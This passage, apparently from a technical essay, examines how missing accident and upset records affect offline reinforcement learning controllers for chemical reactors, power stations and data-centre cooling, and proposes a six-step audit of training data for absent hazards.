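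An end mark without a penalty works here only because normal running earns points. If normal running lost points instead, stopping early would lose fewer, and both learners would learn to trip the reactor.

Li and colleagues faced this problem on Hopper and Walker2d. An end mark adds a state to the data in which the robot can remain forever, so a pessimistic controller could "stay within support by falling". They therefore deleted the final row of each fall when they trained on wrong rewards. To check the effect of the deletion itself, they also tried it with the true rewards. The effect varied by algorithm. On the medium Walker2d data, ATAC's score barely changed, from 87 to 86, but CQL's dropped from 81 to 2 and that of IQL, another popular algorithm, from 78 to 39. Li and colleagues suggest that training may become unstable without end marks.

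Partial deletion is even riskier. Suppose that adding initiator at 356 K tripped the reactor in three of ten recorded cases. If an engineer deletes those three rows, seven successes remain, and the action looks safe and reasonably well covered. Pessimism can't correct this, because the remaining rows are no longer a fair sample of the action's outcomes. Keeping the trips in the data and penalising them is safer.

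### Keeping the upsets or removing them

Well-coded trips show a controller what to avoid, but it also needs examples of recovery to learn how to recover from an upset that has already begun. Most of those examples are in the periods that engineers tend to delete.

However, keeping these periods extends the support to higher temperatures, so pessimism no longer keeps the controller away from those temperatures, and it must depend on the rewards to avoid them. The mixed Hopper data gave a better controller than the medium data with the true reward, but a worse one with wrong rewards. On a plant, rewards that don't account for the damage from a runaway are wrong in an important way.

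The better choice depends on where the upsets come from. Suppose outside disturbances push the reactor above 356 K twelve times a year, whatever the controller does (all the numbers in this example are invented). A controller trained without upsets lets half of them reach the trip, which makes six trips a year. One trained with upsets lets only a tenth reach it, but it also runs hotter and causes some extra upsets. It still has fewer trips if it causes fewer than 48 extra upsets a year, because a tenth of 60 is six. Recovery data are therefore very useful if most upsets come from failing pumps or changes in the feed. Removing upsets from the training data makes more sense if the controller's own actions cause most of them, or if an operator reliably takes over as soon as the reactor leaves its normal range.

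An engineer can get some of both benefits by keeping the upsets in the training data and adding a penalty for entering them. The penalty discourages the controller from entering upsets, and the data still include some examples of recovery. But in the earlier five-year record, operators ended only 28 upsets. If each recovery took three half-hour steps, only 84 of about 87,600 rows would show recovery. With so few examples, the count penalty at these temperatures would be large for every action and smallest for the actions operators took most often, so the controller would mostly copy the operators.

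## What have simulations and working plants shown so far?

In simulations, offline reinforcement learning has outperformed the ordinary controllers that produced its data, and several working plants report lower energy use with learned models. Neither result shows how much missing accidents matter. To measure that, a researcher would train one controller on data that includes the hazardous runs and another on data without them, then test both in the same emergency. None of the process-control studies described here did this. The closest is still Li and colleagues' experiment with small simulated robots, in which controllers trained without the unsafe rows stayed within the cost limit in nine of 16 tasks.

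### Learning from a hundred tunings

Durkin and colleagues gave learned controllers three tasks on the simulated polymer reactor. The first, start-up, raises the polymer concentration from 0 to 100 kg/m³ while holding the temperature at 350 K. The second moves the reactor to the 355 K product, which has 90 kg/m³ of polymer, and the third moves it back. The data for each task came from the 100 runs described earlier, which used randomly tuned PI controllers (PID controllers without the derivative term).

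They compared behaviour cloning with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method that never estimates the value of an untried action. Alongside Q, IQL fits a function V(s), which estimates what a state is worth if the controller picks one of the better actions recorded there. Training adjusts V to reduce this error:

$$\text{error}=\begin{cases}\tau u^2 & \text{if } u>0\\ (1-\tau)u^2 & \text{if } u\le 0\end{cases}\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

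With τ at 0.9, the value Durkin and colleagues used, a recorded action whose Q exceeds V raises V nine times as much as an action that falls short by the same amount lowers it. The policy then learns to copy the recorded actions, each weighted by e^{5(Q−V)}, so an action whose Q exceeds V by 0.5 counts about 12 times as much as one whose Q equals V.

In the table, 0 is the score of the worst PI run for each task, and 100 is the score of the best. The correction is an extra layer that adjusts each action before the reactor receives it.

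| Controller (average score) | Start-up | To 355 K | Back to 350 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI controllers in the data | 39 | 53 | 41 |
| Cloning | 41 | 73 | 5 |
| Cloning with correction | 66 | 81 | 67 |
| IQL | 99 | 89 | 88 |
| IQL with correction | 97 | 90 | 89 |

IQL performed nearly as well as the best PI run in every task, although most of its data came from much worse runs. Cloning did badly on the return to 350 K because many of the PI controllers corrected the polymer concentration slowly, and the clone learned to do the same.

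The start-up and the move to 355 K could both end in a runaway with aggressive tunings, so the data may include runaways. Durkin and colleagues don't report how many of the 300 runs ended in one, or how often the learned controllers caused one. They tested the controllers on the same tasks that had produced the data, with no failed pump or fouled jacket, so the scores measure how well the controllers ran a healthy reactor, not the effect of missing accidents.

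### A correction layer based on the setpoint

Durkin and colleagues added the correction because offline controllers tended to settle slightly away from their targets and to perform poorly close to them. The layer uses a second network, trained on the same data, to predict a cost for each state and action. The cost is the polymer error in kg/m³ plus the temperature error in kelvin, both taken as positive numbers. When the policy proposes an action, the layer works out how the predicted cost would change with slightly more or less initiator and a slightly warmer or cooler jacket, and moves the action in the direction that lowers it:

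$$a_{\text{new}}=a-\eta\,\nabla_a\hat c(s,a)$$

Here ĉ is the predicted cost and η sets the step size. An ordinary network's predicted cost might have many dips, and small downhill steps could end in one that isn't the lowest. Durkin and colleagues therefore used a network that is convex in the action, so its cost surface for any given state is shaped like a bowl. The network has this shape because the weights between layers on the path from the action to the cost are never negative, and the activation functions never decrease or curve downwards. These restrictions don't apply to the part of the network that processes the state.

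Convexity made the predictions worse. On the return to 350 K, the convex network's average error was 2.20, against 0.47 for an ordinary network. Yet the convex network gave steadier control, so an engineer choosing between them by prediction error would have picked the worse one for control. The two often differed on whether to warm or cool the jacket. Durkin and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network relied mostly on the state and learned little about the effect of the action.

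The layer's largest gain, from 5 to 67, came on the return to 350 K, the task in which Durkin and colleagues expect the least danger of runaway. The layer hardly changed IQL's average scores, but it raised IQL's worst start-up score from 73 to 81, and the worst case arguably matters more for safety than the average. Durkin and colleagues also had to tune the step size because overly large steps caused overshoot and instability.

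The layer is presented as a safety mechanism, but its cost function measures distance from the setpoint, not danger. In an invented example, the reactor is at 358 K with a target of 350 K, and has 70 kg/m³ of polymer with a target of 100, so the cost is 8 + 30 = 38. Adding initiator would bring the polymer to 80 and the temperature to 361 K, lowering the cost to 11 + 20 = 31. The layer would therefore favour adding initiator to an overheated reactor, which would trip on reaching 360 K.

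Durkin and colleagues suggest including limits on pressure, flow and temperature in the objective function. The network would still have to predict which actions break those limits, and it would have to extrapolate if the record contains no violations.

### A reward without a runaway penalty

In HOFLON, Durkin and colleagues studied the reactor start-up again, using 100 new PI-controlled runs. This time the learned controllers had data on the initiator and radicals inside the tank. This removes one danger described earlier, a build-up of initiator that no instrument shows, but few real plants could provide these data.

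HOFLON does without a policy network. It fits Q directly to the total reward that each recorded run went on to earn, so it avoids the cascade of overestimates in ordinary Q-learning. It also trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses the 11 numbers describing a state and action into four and then tries to reconstruct them. The reconstruction is good for familiar combinations and poor for strange ones, so its error, φ, can serve as a measure of unfamiliarity. Every half hour an optimiser searches for the action that maximises

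$$\hat Q(s,a)-\lambda_1\,\phi(s,a)-\lambda_2\,\lVert a-a_{\text{previous}}\rVert^2$$

The last term discourages sudden changes. The penalty on unfamiliar actions is soft, so a large enough predicted gain can outweigh it. Durkin and colleagues accept that the optimiser could still exploit errors in Q.

Across 100 test start-ups, HOFLON averaged a reward of 13,044, compared with 10,583 for IQL and 10,135 for the PI controllers. Its typical temperature error was about 1 K, half that of the PI controllers. The tests used the same range of starting conditions and the same measurement noise as the training data.

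Durkin and colleagues say some of the recorded runs "verge on unsafe" and argue that such runs help a policy become robust. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a policy without those runs. The autoencoder also learns to treat such runs as familiar, so its penalty won't steer the controller away from them.

HOFLON's reward would also do little to steer the controller away from a runaway. It depends on squared errors relative to the setpoints and doesn't include the first study's penalty of 1,000 for a runaway. A temperature of 400 K is 14 percent above its setpoint, so it counts the same as a polymer concentration 14 percent off target. A start-up that ran away could therefore score no worse, at that moment, than one that was making slightly too little polymer.

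The version of IQL in this comparison also gives extra weight to lucky runs, as well as to good actions, because it fits V to the returns of whole runs. In a made-up example, 100 runs pass through the same state, after which 99 earn 10 points each and one loses 1,000. The average return is −0.1, but with τ at 0.9 the fitted V is 8.9. V would barely reflect a rare disaster that cancels out all the profit, even though the data include it. HOFLON fits its own Q to the average return, so it doesn't have this bias.

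Durkin and colleagues also tested HOFLON on a simulated paper machine, again with data from 100 PI-controlled runs. The task was to change the paper grade, increasing its weight from 64 to 102 grams per square metre and its ash content from 7 to 17 percent. HOFLON controlled ash and moisture better than the PI controllers or IQL, but weight slightly worse. The experiment doesn't show how missing accident data affects a controller, because a poor grade change wastes paper rather than causing an accident, and the simulated machine is a linear model with no equivalent of the reactor's runaway threshold.

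### Keeping only the best batches

A smaller study is more relevant to the question because it varied which data the controller learned from. Sobhani, Elmaz and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Data-driven Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fed-batch Process Control*, used 44 laboratory batches of a confidential exothermic reaction. Unwanted side reactions could make the product too thick and ruin the batch. The batches followed two recipes, which differed mainly in how long feeding lasted. Human experts had optimised four of the batches, called the "golden" batches.

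They replayed the recorded actions in a simulator, trained controllers on the simulated measurements, and tested them in the same simulator. The reward measured how closely each batch followed the experts' setpoints, and values nearer zero are better. Conservative Q-learning, one of the pessimistic methods described earlier, did best of the four algorithms tested. The table shows its results with three choices of training data.

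| Training data | Average reward in the data | Best reward of the controller |
|---|---|---|
| All 44 batches | −26.5 | −13.4 |
| One recipe only | −24.5 | −9.9 |
| Four golden batches | −6.8 | −7.5 |

Training on the golden batches produced the best controller, though it performed slightly worse than those batches. The other two controllers outperformed their training data by at least 13 points. Sobhani and colleagues report that training on the golden batches alone easily led to overfitting, and conclude that the higher score came at the expense of generalisation. They don't report a separate test in unfamiliar conditions, so the size of that loss is unknown.

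Discarding 40 ordinary batches resembles deleting the upsets from a plant's record, but it left a golden dataset that was both better than the full one and 11 times smaller. Either difference could have caused the overfitting, and training on four ordinary batches would have helped to separate their effects. Sobhani and colleagues also don't report how many of the 44 batches failed, so the study can't show what happens when failures are missing.

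Two other results bear on safety. Compared with one of the golden batches, a trained controller followed the experts' concentrations closely but their temperatures less well (a correlation of about 0.7), partly because the simulator modelled heat less accurately than mass. Measurement noise of 8 percent cut the average reward by about 3 percent, but noise of 10 percent cut it by 15 percent, so a test at only 8 percent would have made the controller look more robust than it was.

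A cleaner experiment would be fairly easy to run, since Durkin and colleagues have released HOFLON's simulators and datasets. A researcher could train one controller on start-ups that include temperatures above 360 K and another on the same number of start-ups that never exceed that temperature, then simulate a cooling failure with each controller and count the runaways.

### Plants that learned from their own records

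Working plants can't run that experiment, but some have used controllers trained on ordinary operating records. *DeepThermal* (2022), by Zhan, Xu and colleagues, describes an early case at four coal-fired power stations in China. The team trained the system on one to two years of records from more than 800 sensors, leaving out older data because the equipment had since changed or worn. After merging similar measurements and resampling the rest every 20 to 30 seconds, they typically had one to two million rows.

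The system first learns a model of the boiler from these rows, then trains a policy partly on real data and partly on the model's predictions. Two checks limit the damage from bad predictions. The first discards any prediction that changes too much in response to small random errors in the inputs. This catches erratic predictions but can miss wrong ones that vary smoothly. For example, the straight-line reactor model from earlier would do no worse on this check at 370 K, where it was badly wrong, than at 350 K.

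The second check reduces the reward *r* for state-action pairs that are rare in the record:

$$r_{\text{new}}=\frac{r}{1+\kappa\,(p_{\min}-p)}\qquad\text{if } p<p_{\min}$$

Here *p* measures how common the pair is, *p*_min is a threshold and κ sets the strength of the penalty. All the rewards are positive, and the penalty can shrink them towards zero but can't make them negative. A second value function adds up violations of the limits on load, pressure and temperature, and training keeps the expected total below a threshold. For conditions outside the record, the learned model also estimates these violations. Zhan and colleagues tested this constraint separately on a simulated running robot, with a limit on how hard it could drive its joints.

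Each test at the power stations lasted between an hour and an hour and a half, and operators carried out the system's recommended actions. At the Nanning station, combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 percentage points at three different loads. These gains were measured against efficiency at the start of each test, so they would include the effects of anything else that changed during the test. Zhan and colleagues don't say whether the records included boiler trips or other dangerous events. A few hours of testing with operators at the controls couldn't have shown whether a lack of such records mattered.

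A more recent system controlled the equipment directly and for much longer. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for the fans and water valves that cool a commercial data centre. The training problem was similar to that in a process plant, because the records came from conventional controllers and covered a narrow range of conditions. The researchers report that the controller cut the cooling system's energy use by 14 to 21 percent during 2,000 hours of tests, without violating any safety or operating limit.

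The server-room model uses physics to compensate for the narrow data. One part predicts how the room will change, another predicts the same change in reverse, and training penalises any disagreement between the two. This adds a constraint beyond fitting the recorded temperatures.

The reward also helps, because the penalty for heat doesn't depend on the record containing any overheating. For each sensor in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers, the reward subtracts a multiple of

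$$\ln\left(1+e^{\,T-T_{\text{limit}}}\right)$$

The penalty is 0.13 at two degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and about 5 at five degrees above it. The controller therefore loses reward as the temperature approaches the limit, and can learn to keep away from the limit without ever having crossed it. This works because the danger is a temperature, which sensors measure directly and engineers know how to limit. Applied to the level reading at Texas City, the same formula would have given a smaller and smaller penalty as the tower filled.

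The 2,000 hours are far more convincing than an hour-long test, but they cover less than three months. By the rule of three, they are consistent with up to 3 violations per 2,000 hours, or about one every four weeks, even if every hour counts as an independent trial. Zhan and colleagues don't tolerate violations at a production site either, so they built a small test room with 22 servers for their full comparison of control methods. This is a sensible way to study risky conditions, but few chemical plants could build an equivalent.

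### Plants that learned from simulations

Other companies have relied mainly on simulators. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, an undated trade article, Aramco and the automation company Yokogawa have used several learned controllers at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia to run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with an amine solvent. Yokogawa built a detailed simulator of the plant, trained the controllers in it and exposed them to a wide range of disturbances. It then introduced them one section at a time and left the plant's interlocks and other safety functions in place.

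The article reports preliminary reductions of 10 to 15 percent in amine and steam use and about 5 percent in electricity use, with far fewer manual interventions. It doesn't describe the baseline, the length of the comparison, or the disturbances, so it's unclear whether the disturbances included the equipment failures that lead to accidents. The article also claims that the controllers can adapt to situations they weren't explicitly trained on. That would be very valuable, but Engineer Live reports no test of it.

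Fewer manual interventions may mean that the plant is running more steadily, but they also mean that its future records will contain fewer examples of an operator recovering from an upset.

The trade magazine Chemical Processing reported in November 2026 that the German chemical company Evonik was using learned models in its C4 chemicals business at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. The company ran more than a million process simulations and used them to build hybrid models that recommend operating conditions within seconds. In one distillation process, which separates 1-butene, Evonik's researchers found that average daily steam use fell by 6 percent after operators began using the models in late 2024. The product stayed within its specifications. Operators still review each recommendation before they act, though Evonik is working on sending results to the control system automatically.

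Even a million simulations could contain no accidents, so their number matters less than whether any of them cover the conditions that lead to one. Evonik wanted to find conditions that save energy while the product meets its specifications, and simulations for that purpose needn't include a failed pump or a blocked valve. GlobeNewswire's *Evonik and Imubit launch AI pilot in Singapore* (2026), a press release, announces that Evonik is also piloting models built from plant data by Imubit, which removes upsets from its training data.

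### Savings and reported accidents

The companies or researchers who built the systems reported all of these savings, and such figures can be hard to check. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Google's reported 40 percent cut in cooling energy, published in 2016, later drew criticism for a lack of peer review and reproducibility.

Even accurate savings figures don't measure accident risk. A 6 percent fall in steam use shows up within months, but a large rise in accident risk can stay hidden for decades. For the hypothetical polymer reactor described earlier, most five-year records would contain no runaway even if runaways became ten times as frequent.

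None of these accounts of working plants mentions an accident or near miss caused by a learned controller. This is weak evidence that the controllers are safe, because the accounts come from the people who built or bought the systems and mostly focus on efficiency. Such events may also have happened at other plants. In the United States, for example, owners don't have to tell the CSB about a controller's bad action if an operator or interlock corrected it in time.

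Operators at the power stations or at Evonik could refuse a dangerous recommendation, and the interlocks at Fadhili could block it, so a problem would probably show first as a refusal, a blocked action or a trip. A plant could count these events per thousand hours before and after it installed the controller, and compare the two periods long before it had enough data to compare accidents. Apart from the data centre's report of no violations, none of these accounts includes such a count.

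## How can a dataset be checked for missing accidents?

An engineer can audit the training data for missing accidents before a plant installs its learned controller, whereas counts of trips and refused recommendations can reveal a problem only afterward. Each of the six steps below finds a different kind of gap. Process plants already carry out parts of these steps, and the rest come from other fields, but the full sequence is not an established procedure.

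| Step | Finds | Misses | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the deleted periods | Upsets that engineers removed | Data lost before the engineer received the record | Plants clean data routinely; the written log comes from guidance on autonomous systems |
| 2. Compare the data with logs and reports | Known upsets that are absent from the training set | Upsets that nobody noticed or logged | Documented in process plants, except capture-recapture, which comes from ecology |
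| 3. Count the data for each hazard | Known hazards with little or no data | Hazards that the plant's safety study overlooked | Plants do the safety study; counting data against it comes from guidance on AI |
| 4. Measure support | Situations and actions far from the data | Dangers that depend on something unmeasured | Machine learning |
| 5. Count the interrupted upsets | Outcomes that a trip or an operator cut short | Interventions with no record | Plants log trips; the statistics of censoring come largely from medicine |
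| 6. Find the most influential records | Conclusions that depend on a few events | Events that are not in the data | Statistics and machine learning |

### Step 1: deleted periods

The engineer lines up the time stamps in the training set with those in the historian and finds a reason for every missing row. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the safety argument for a learned component, includes a similar record, the data generation log, which covers decisions about collecting, cleaning and adding to the data. Siang and colleagues write that engineers in process plants often make such decisions in ad hoc discussions that the literature doesn't describe.

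For the polymer reactor, an invented list might account for 4,600 missing half-hours out of 87,600:

| Reason for deletion | Half-hours | Hottest deleted reading |
|---|---|---|
| Planned shutdown | 3,600 | 331 K |
| Faulty thermometer | 400 | 359 K |
| Start-up | 360 | 353 K |
| Upset | 180 | 361 K |
| No reason found | 60 | 358 K |

The engineer should first look at the 60 half-hours without a reason, then at the "faulty" reading of 359 K. If a second thermometer also read 359 K, or the maintenance records show no fault, the reactor was probably that hot and the row belongs with the upsets. Siang and colleagues also suggest checking whether the mass and energy balances add up, which helps when there is no second instrument.

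The engineer has to compare the values as well as the time stamps, because software may have filled a gap with estimated values. For example, the training set could contain a row for 15:30 that gives 354 K, in line with the neighbouring rows, where the historian shows a trip.

The list can't include a peak that the data historian never stored, or data that a supplier removed before handing over the file. It also goes out of date whenever somebody retrains the controller. *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026), an essay by a consultant with a long career in process automation, argues that plants need change management for data sources as well as for models. Nobody could then add a filter without a review.

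### Step 2: logs, notes and reports

The engineer next lists every known upset at the plant. Siang and colleagues recommend alarm data and the notes that operators write at shift changes as guides to abnormal conditions. Trip logs and incident reports add further events. The engineer then checks that the training set contains the hours before, during and after each upset.

The comparison can go wrong if the engineer counts alarms without first grouping them into events. At Texas City, for example, 65 high-level alarms came from only 19 startups. It can also go wrong if equipment from different suppliers keeps different time. Siang and colleagues warn that unsynchronised clocks can invalidate an analysis of a whole plant. An alarm log that is an hour out could make one upset look like two.

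Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, can estimate how many upsets, if any, are missing from all the logs. To count the fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and see what share of it is marked. On a plant, two lists of events can take the place of the two catches.

Suppose the reactor's alarm log contains 40 upsets, the shift notes contain 15, and 10 appear in both (invented numbers). The alarm log includes 10 of the 15 upsets in the notes, or two-thirds. If it includes two-thirds of all upsets, the total is

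$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{40\times 15}{10}=60$$

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the overlap. The lists name 45 different upsets between them, so about 15 appear in neither. With an overlap of only 10, the estimate is rough, and a 95 percent interval would run from about 45 to 75.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an upset in the notes is no more likely than any other to be in the alarm log. This assumption is doubtful on a plant, because severe upsets tend to appear in both lists. The invented reactor below produces the same lists but has had 130 upsets.

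| | True number | In alarm log | In shift notes | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe upsets | 20 | 18 | 10 | 9 |
| Mild upsets | 110 | 22 | 5 | 1 |
| All upsets | 130 | 40 | 15 | 10 |

The formula still gives 60, less than half the true number. It correctly gives 20 and 110 when applied separately to severe and mild upsets, but the estimate for mild upsets depends on a single shared event. With two shared events, that estimate would have been 55.

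The estimate can also be too high. If operators don't bother to write down upsets that the alarm system has already logged, the overlap will be too small. Poor matching has the same effect. In the original example, missing two of the ten matches because of a wrong clock would raise the estimate from 60 to 75.

Capture-recapture estimates only the number of events that had some chance of appearing in each list. It cannot account for an event like the valve flushing at Clairton, which workers treated as normal and for which there may have been no alarm.

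An engineer can also search the historian for upsets without relying on anybody's notes. Siang and colleagues describe the R-statistic, a ratio of two variances that is close to 1 when the plant is steady. One variance measures how far readings lie from their recent average, and the other measures how much each reading differs from the one before it. Random noise affects both equally, but a sustained climb affects the first much more. In a simple version of the calculation, a temperature that rises by 1 K per reading for ten readings, with noise of 0.5 K, gives a ratio of about 12.6. Planned changes between products also raise the ratio, so somebody has to check which results are upsets. Compression also distorts the ratio by changing the small variations it depends on.

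### Step 3: a table of hazards

The logs mostly contain upsets that the plant has already had. To find dangers that may never have occurred there, the engineer can start from the plant's hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In this study, a team goes through the plant section by section and combines words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and temperature. For each combination, such as "no coolant flow", the team lists possible causes, consequences and safeguards.

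An international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, links hazard analysis to data. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It sets four criteria, which amount to these questions:

- Do the datasets include every safety-related scenario in the hazard analysis?
- For each risk, do the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause it?
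- For each of those situations, are the test data numerous and diverse enough?
- Do the results stay stable when the inputs vary in ways that a person would regard as the same situation?

An invented table for the reactor could begin to answer these questions for the 45 upsets in the logs.

| Cause of overheating | Upsets found | Upsets in the training set | Hottest reading in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
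| Feed arrives too warm | 23 | 14 | 356 K |
| Initiator valve sticks open | 5 | 1 | 354 K |
| Coolant pump stops | 2 | 0 | None |
| Thermometer reads too low | 0 | 0 | None |
| Unreacted initiator builds up | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| No cause found | 15 | 5 | 355 K |

Of the 20 upsets in the training set, 14 have the same cause and none involves a failed pump, so the total alone doesn't show whether the data is adequate. The set records no upsets caused by a faulty thermometer, but some may have occurred, because a thermometer that reads too low would hide the upset it caused. Nobody can count the cases of unreacted initiator, because the reactor has no instrument to measure it.

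University of York guidance distinguishes balance, which compares the groups within a dataset, from completeness, which compares the dataset with the conditions in which the system will operate. Deleting warm-feed upsets until every cause had the same number of examples would improve the balance, but the pump failures would still be missing.

The table grows quickly when the engineer adds operating conditions. AMLAS gives a driving example with 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which make 16,856 combinations. For the reactor, five causes, two products, three levels of jacket fouling and four seasons make 120. The 30 upsets with a known cause could fill at most 30 of these, so at least 90 would be empty. TR 5469 mentions combinatorial testing, a technique from ordinary software that often checks pairs of conditions rather than every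 full combination. The five causes and four seasons make only 20 pairs, which 30 upsets could in principle cover, but 23 of these upsets have the same cause.

Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, recommends using scenarios to decide what data to collect. He contrasts this with the usual machine learning practice of gathering as much existing data as possible, often data collected for other purposes. A plant's operating record is data of this kind. But engineers can't produce pump failures on demand, so for a plant the table will identify many gaps that nobody can fill with real data.

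The table can't include a hazard that the HAZOP team never considered. BP's documents gave no upper limit for the level in the Texas City tower, so a table based on them would have had no row for overfilling. Even a full row doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition notes that training on a well-designed dataset may still fail to produce the intended response to a risk.

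### Step 4: distance from the data

A hazard table counts whole events, so it may not show when a controller takes an unusual action in an ordinary situation. To check for this, the engineer can run the new controller on recorded states and measure how far each pair of state and proposed action is from the nearest pair in the record. Running the controller in a plant model would also show where those actions might lead, as far as the model can be trusted.

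The simplest measure is the distance to the nearest recorded row. To make different units comparable, the engineer divides each difference by that variable's standard deviation, σ:

$$d(x)=\min_i\sqrt{\sum_j\left(\frac{x_j-x_{ij}}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}$$

In an invented example, the controller proposes raising the initiator feed by 0.3 kg/h at 358 K, and the nearest recorded case is a rise of 0.1 kg/h at 356 K. If the standard deviations are 0.1 kg/h and 2 K, dividing each difference by its standard deviation gives a distance of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2. Whether this is large depends on how close recorded cases usually are to one another.

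This measure works less well with many variables. The simulated reactor has nine state variables and two action variables. If all 11 varied independently along bell curves, a typical row among 87,600 would be about 1.4 standard deviations from its nearest neighbour, which is equivalent to a difference of 2.8 K in temperature alone. A state 2.5 K hotter than a recorded one, and otherwise identical, would therefore be closer to the data than a typical row is to its nearest neighbour. Repeating the calculation with only the variables that matter most for each hazard would make such a difference easier to detect.

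Density estimates measure how many rows lie near a point, not just the distance to the closest one, so a single odd row doesn't make the region around it look well covered. DeepThermal's penalty for rare state-action pairs and HOFLON's autoencoder are related measures, but both were designed as parts of controllers, so using them to check a plant's dataset would be a new application.

Another approach is to train several models and see where they disagree. In the earlier example of a reactor with data from 345 to 355 K, a straight line fitted to the heat release gave 103 units at 350 K and 228 at 370 K. A quadratic through the same three points gives 100 and 304. The two models differ by 3 units at 350 K, which is within the data, and by 76 at 370 K, which is outside it. The quadratic also predicts slightly more heat at 370 K than the 300 units the jacket removes, which suggests a possible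 runaway.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence. Two straight lines fitted to different halves of the data would probably agree at 370 K, and both would be wrong. TR 5469 warns that its first two questions are likely to remain unanswered if the AI systems being compared were trained on the same source of data. Even very different models would learn nothing about a failed pump from data that contained no pump failures.

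Dietterich proposes a test of how a model behaves between two neighbouring training examples, *x*₁ and *x*₂. It finds the largest difference between the model *f* and a straight line joining its values at those points:

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\left|f(\alpha x_1+(1-\alpha)x_2)-\alpha f(x_1)-(1-\alpha)f(x_2)\right|$$

A large value means there is a strange bump between the examples. But the test doesn't cover the region beyond the outermost data, and the straight-line reactor model would pass with a difference of zero. Dietterich also notes that the exact calculation may not scale to large models.

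None of these measures would detect the unmeasured build-up of initiator either.

### Step 5: interrupted upsets

The engineer then counts how many of the known upsets settled without intervention. Suppose that of the 45 upsets in the logs, the trip ended two, operators ended 26, and 17 settled on their own (invented numbers). The record then lacks the natural outcome of 28 upsets, or 62 percent, compared with 50 percent in the full set of 60. The share is higher in the logs because people are more likely to record an upset that they had to deal with.

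It is better to make this count separately for each hazard. If the trip cut short both pump failures, the training set has no complete example of how the reactor behaves without coolant, even if the engineer restores both events.

Trips are easy to find in the log, but operator interventions are harder. Siang and colleagues explain that process historians usually have a tag showing whether a control loop is in automatic or manual, often with a name ending in .MODE or .AM. A switch to manual shortly before a temperature peak suggests that an operator stepped in, as does a sudden change of setpoint. Neither would reveal that a colleague opened a manual valve after a radio call.

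Some interrupted upsets never look like near misses. Dietterich gives the example of a self-driving car that must stay two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian jumps out of the way, and the car's software registers no violation. He calls this a counterfactual near miss because the car would have broken the rule if the pedestrian hadn't moved. A reactor that peaked at 356 K because an operator cut the feed in time would be a similar case.

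Finding near misses in which an operator prevented an accident requires estimating what would have happened without the intervention. Dietterich points to formal methods for reasoning about cause and effect, but says that AI still needs methods for detecting these near misses. At a plant, an engineer could replay the upset in a simulator without the operator's action, but the result would be only as reliable as the simulator. In the straight-line reactor model, every upset would settle by itself, so an engineer relying on it would conclude that operators had never prevented anything.

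Medical statisticians have methods for incomplete outcomes, such as those of patients who leave a study early. The standard methods assume that these patients have the same prospects as similar patients who stay. The equivalent assumption for upsets would usually be false, because operators step in when an upset looks bad. Trips are a bigger problem because they end every upset that reaches 360 K, so the data contain no comparable upset that continued.

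### Step 6: influential records and off-policy evaluation

The last step is to find out how much the controller's apparent performance depends on a few records. This requires an estimate of that performance. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new controller would perform using only data from the old one. A common method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded runs in which the old controller happened to act as the new one would:

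$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}\right)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}r_{i,t}$$

Here *n* is the number of runs, *T* is the number of steps in each run, π is the new policy and *b* is the behaviour policy. The fraction compares how likely each policy was to take the recorded action. Multiplying the fractions over a run gives its importance weight, and the last sum is the reward the run earned.

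In an invented example with a single decision, the record contains 200 cases at 356 K. The new controller would increase the initiator feed much more often than the operators did.

| Action | Cases | Average reward | Operators' probability | New controller's probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the feed steady | 160 | 10 | 80% | 50% | 0.625 |
| Cut the feed | 30 | 8 | 15% | 10% | 0.667 |
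| Increase the feed | 10 | 12 | 5% | 40% | 8 |

The weighted average is 10.6 points, against 9.8 for the operators, so the new controller looks better.

Now suppose that one increase in 500 leads to a runaway that loses 5,000 points. The average loss is 10 points per increase, so an increase is really worth 2 points instead of 12. This lowers the new controller's true value to 6.6 and the operators' to 9.3, so the new controller is worse. The chance that ten recorded increases include no runaway is 0.998¹⁰, or about 98 percent, so off-policy evaluation would rank the new controller higher in nearly every such record.

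Reweighting can't prevent this, because it only multiplies recorded rewards by weights. If no run includes the runaway, its penalty is missing from the sum, however large the weights are. As with the earlier estimates for hot running, the method is correct only on average over many records. In the rare record with one runaway, the weight of 8 would lower the estimate by 200 points.

The method has other weaknesses on a plant. If the operators never took an action, the records contain no example of it. If they had never increased the feed, the average weight would have been about 0.6 instead of 1, which is a useful warning sign. The method also requires the behaviour policy, which the engineer usually has to estimate. If the old controller always responded in the same way, a new one that chooses slightly different coolant settings may never match it, in which case every weight is zero.

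Long runs make the weights extreme. If the new controller is 5 percent more likely than the old one to take each recorded action in a 200-step start-up, the run's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A few runs then determine the result, so the effective sample size is very small. Other methods avoid multiplying these probability ratios by learning a value function for the new controller, but this brings back the extrapolation errors of Q-learning and still can't account for unrecorded losses.

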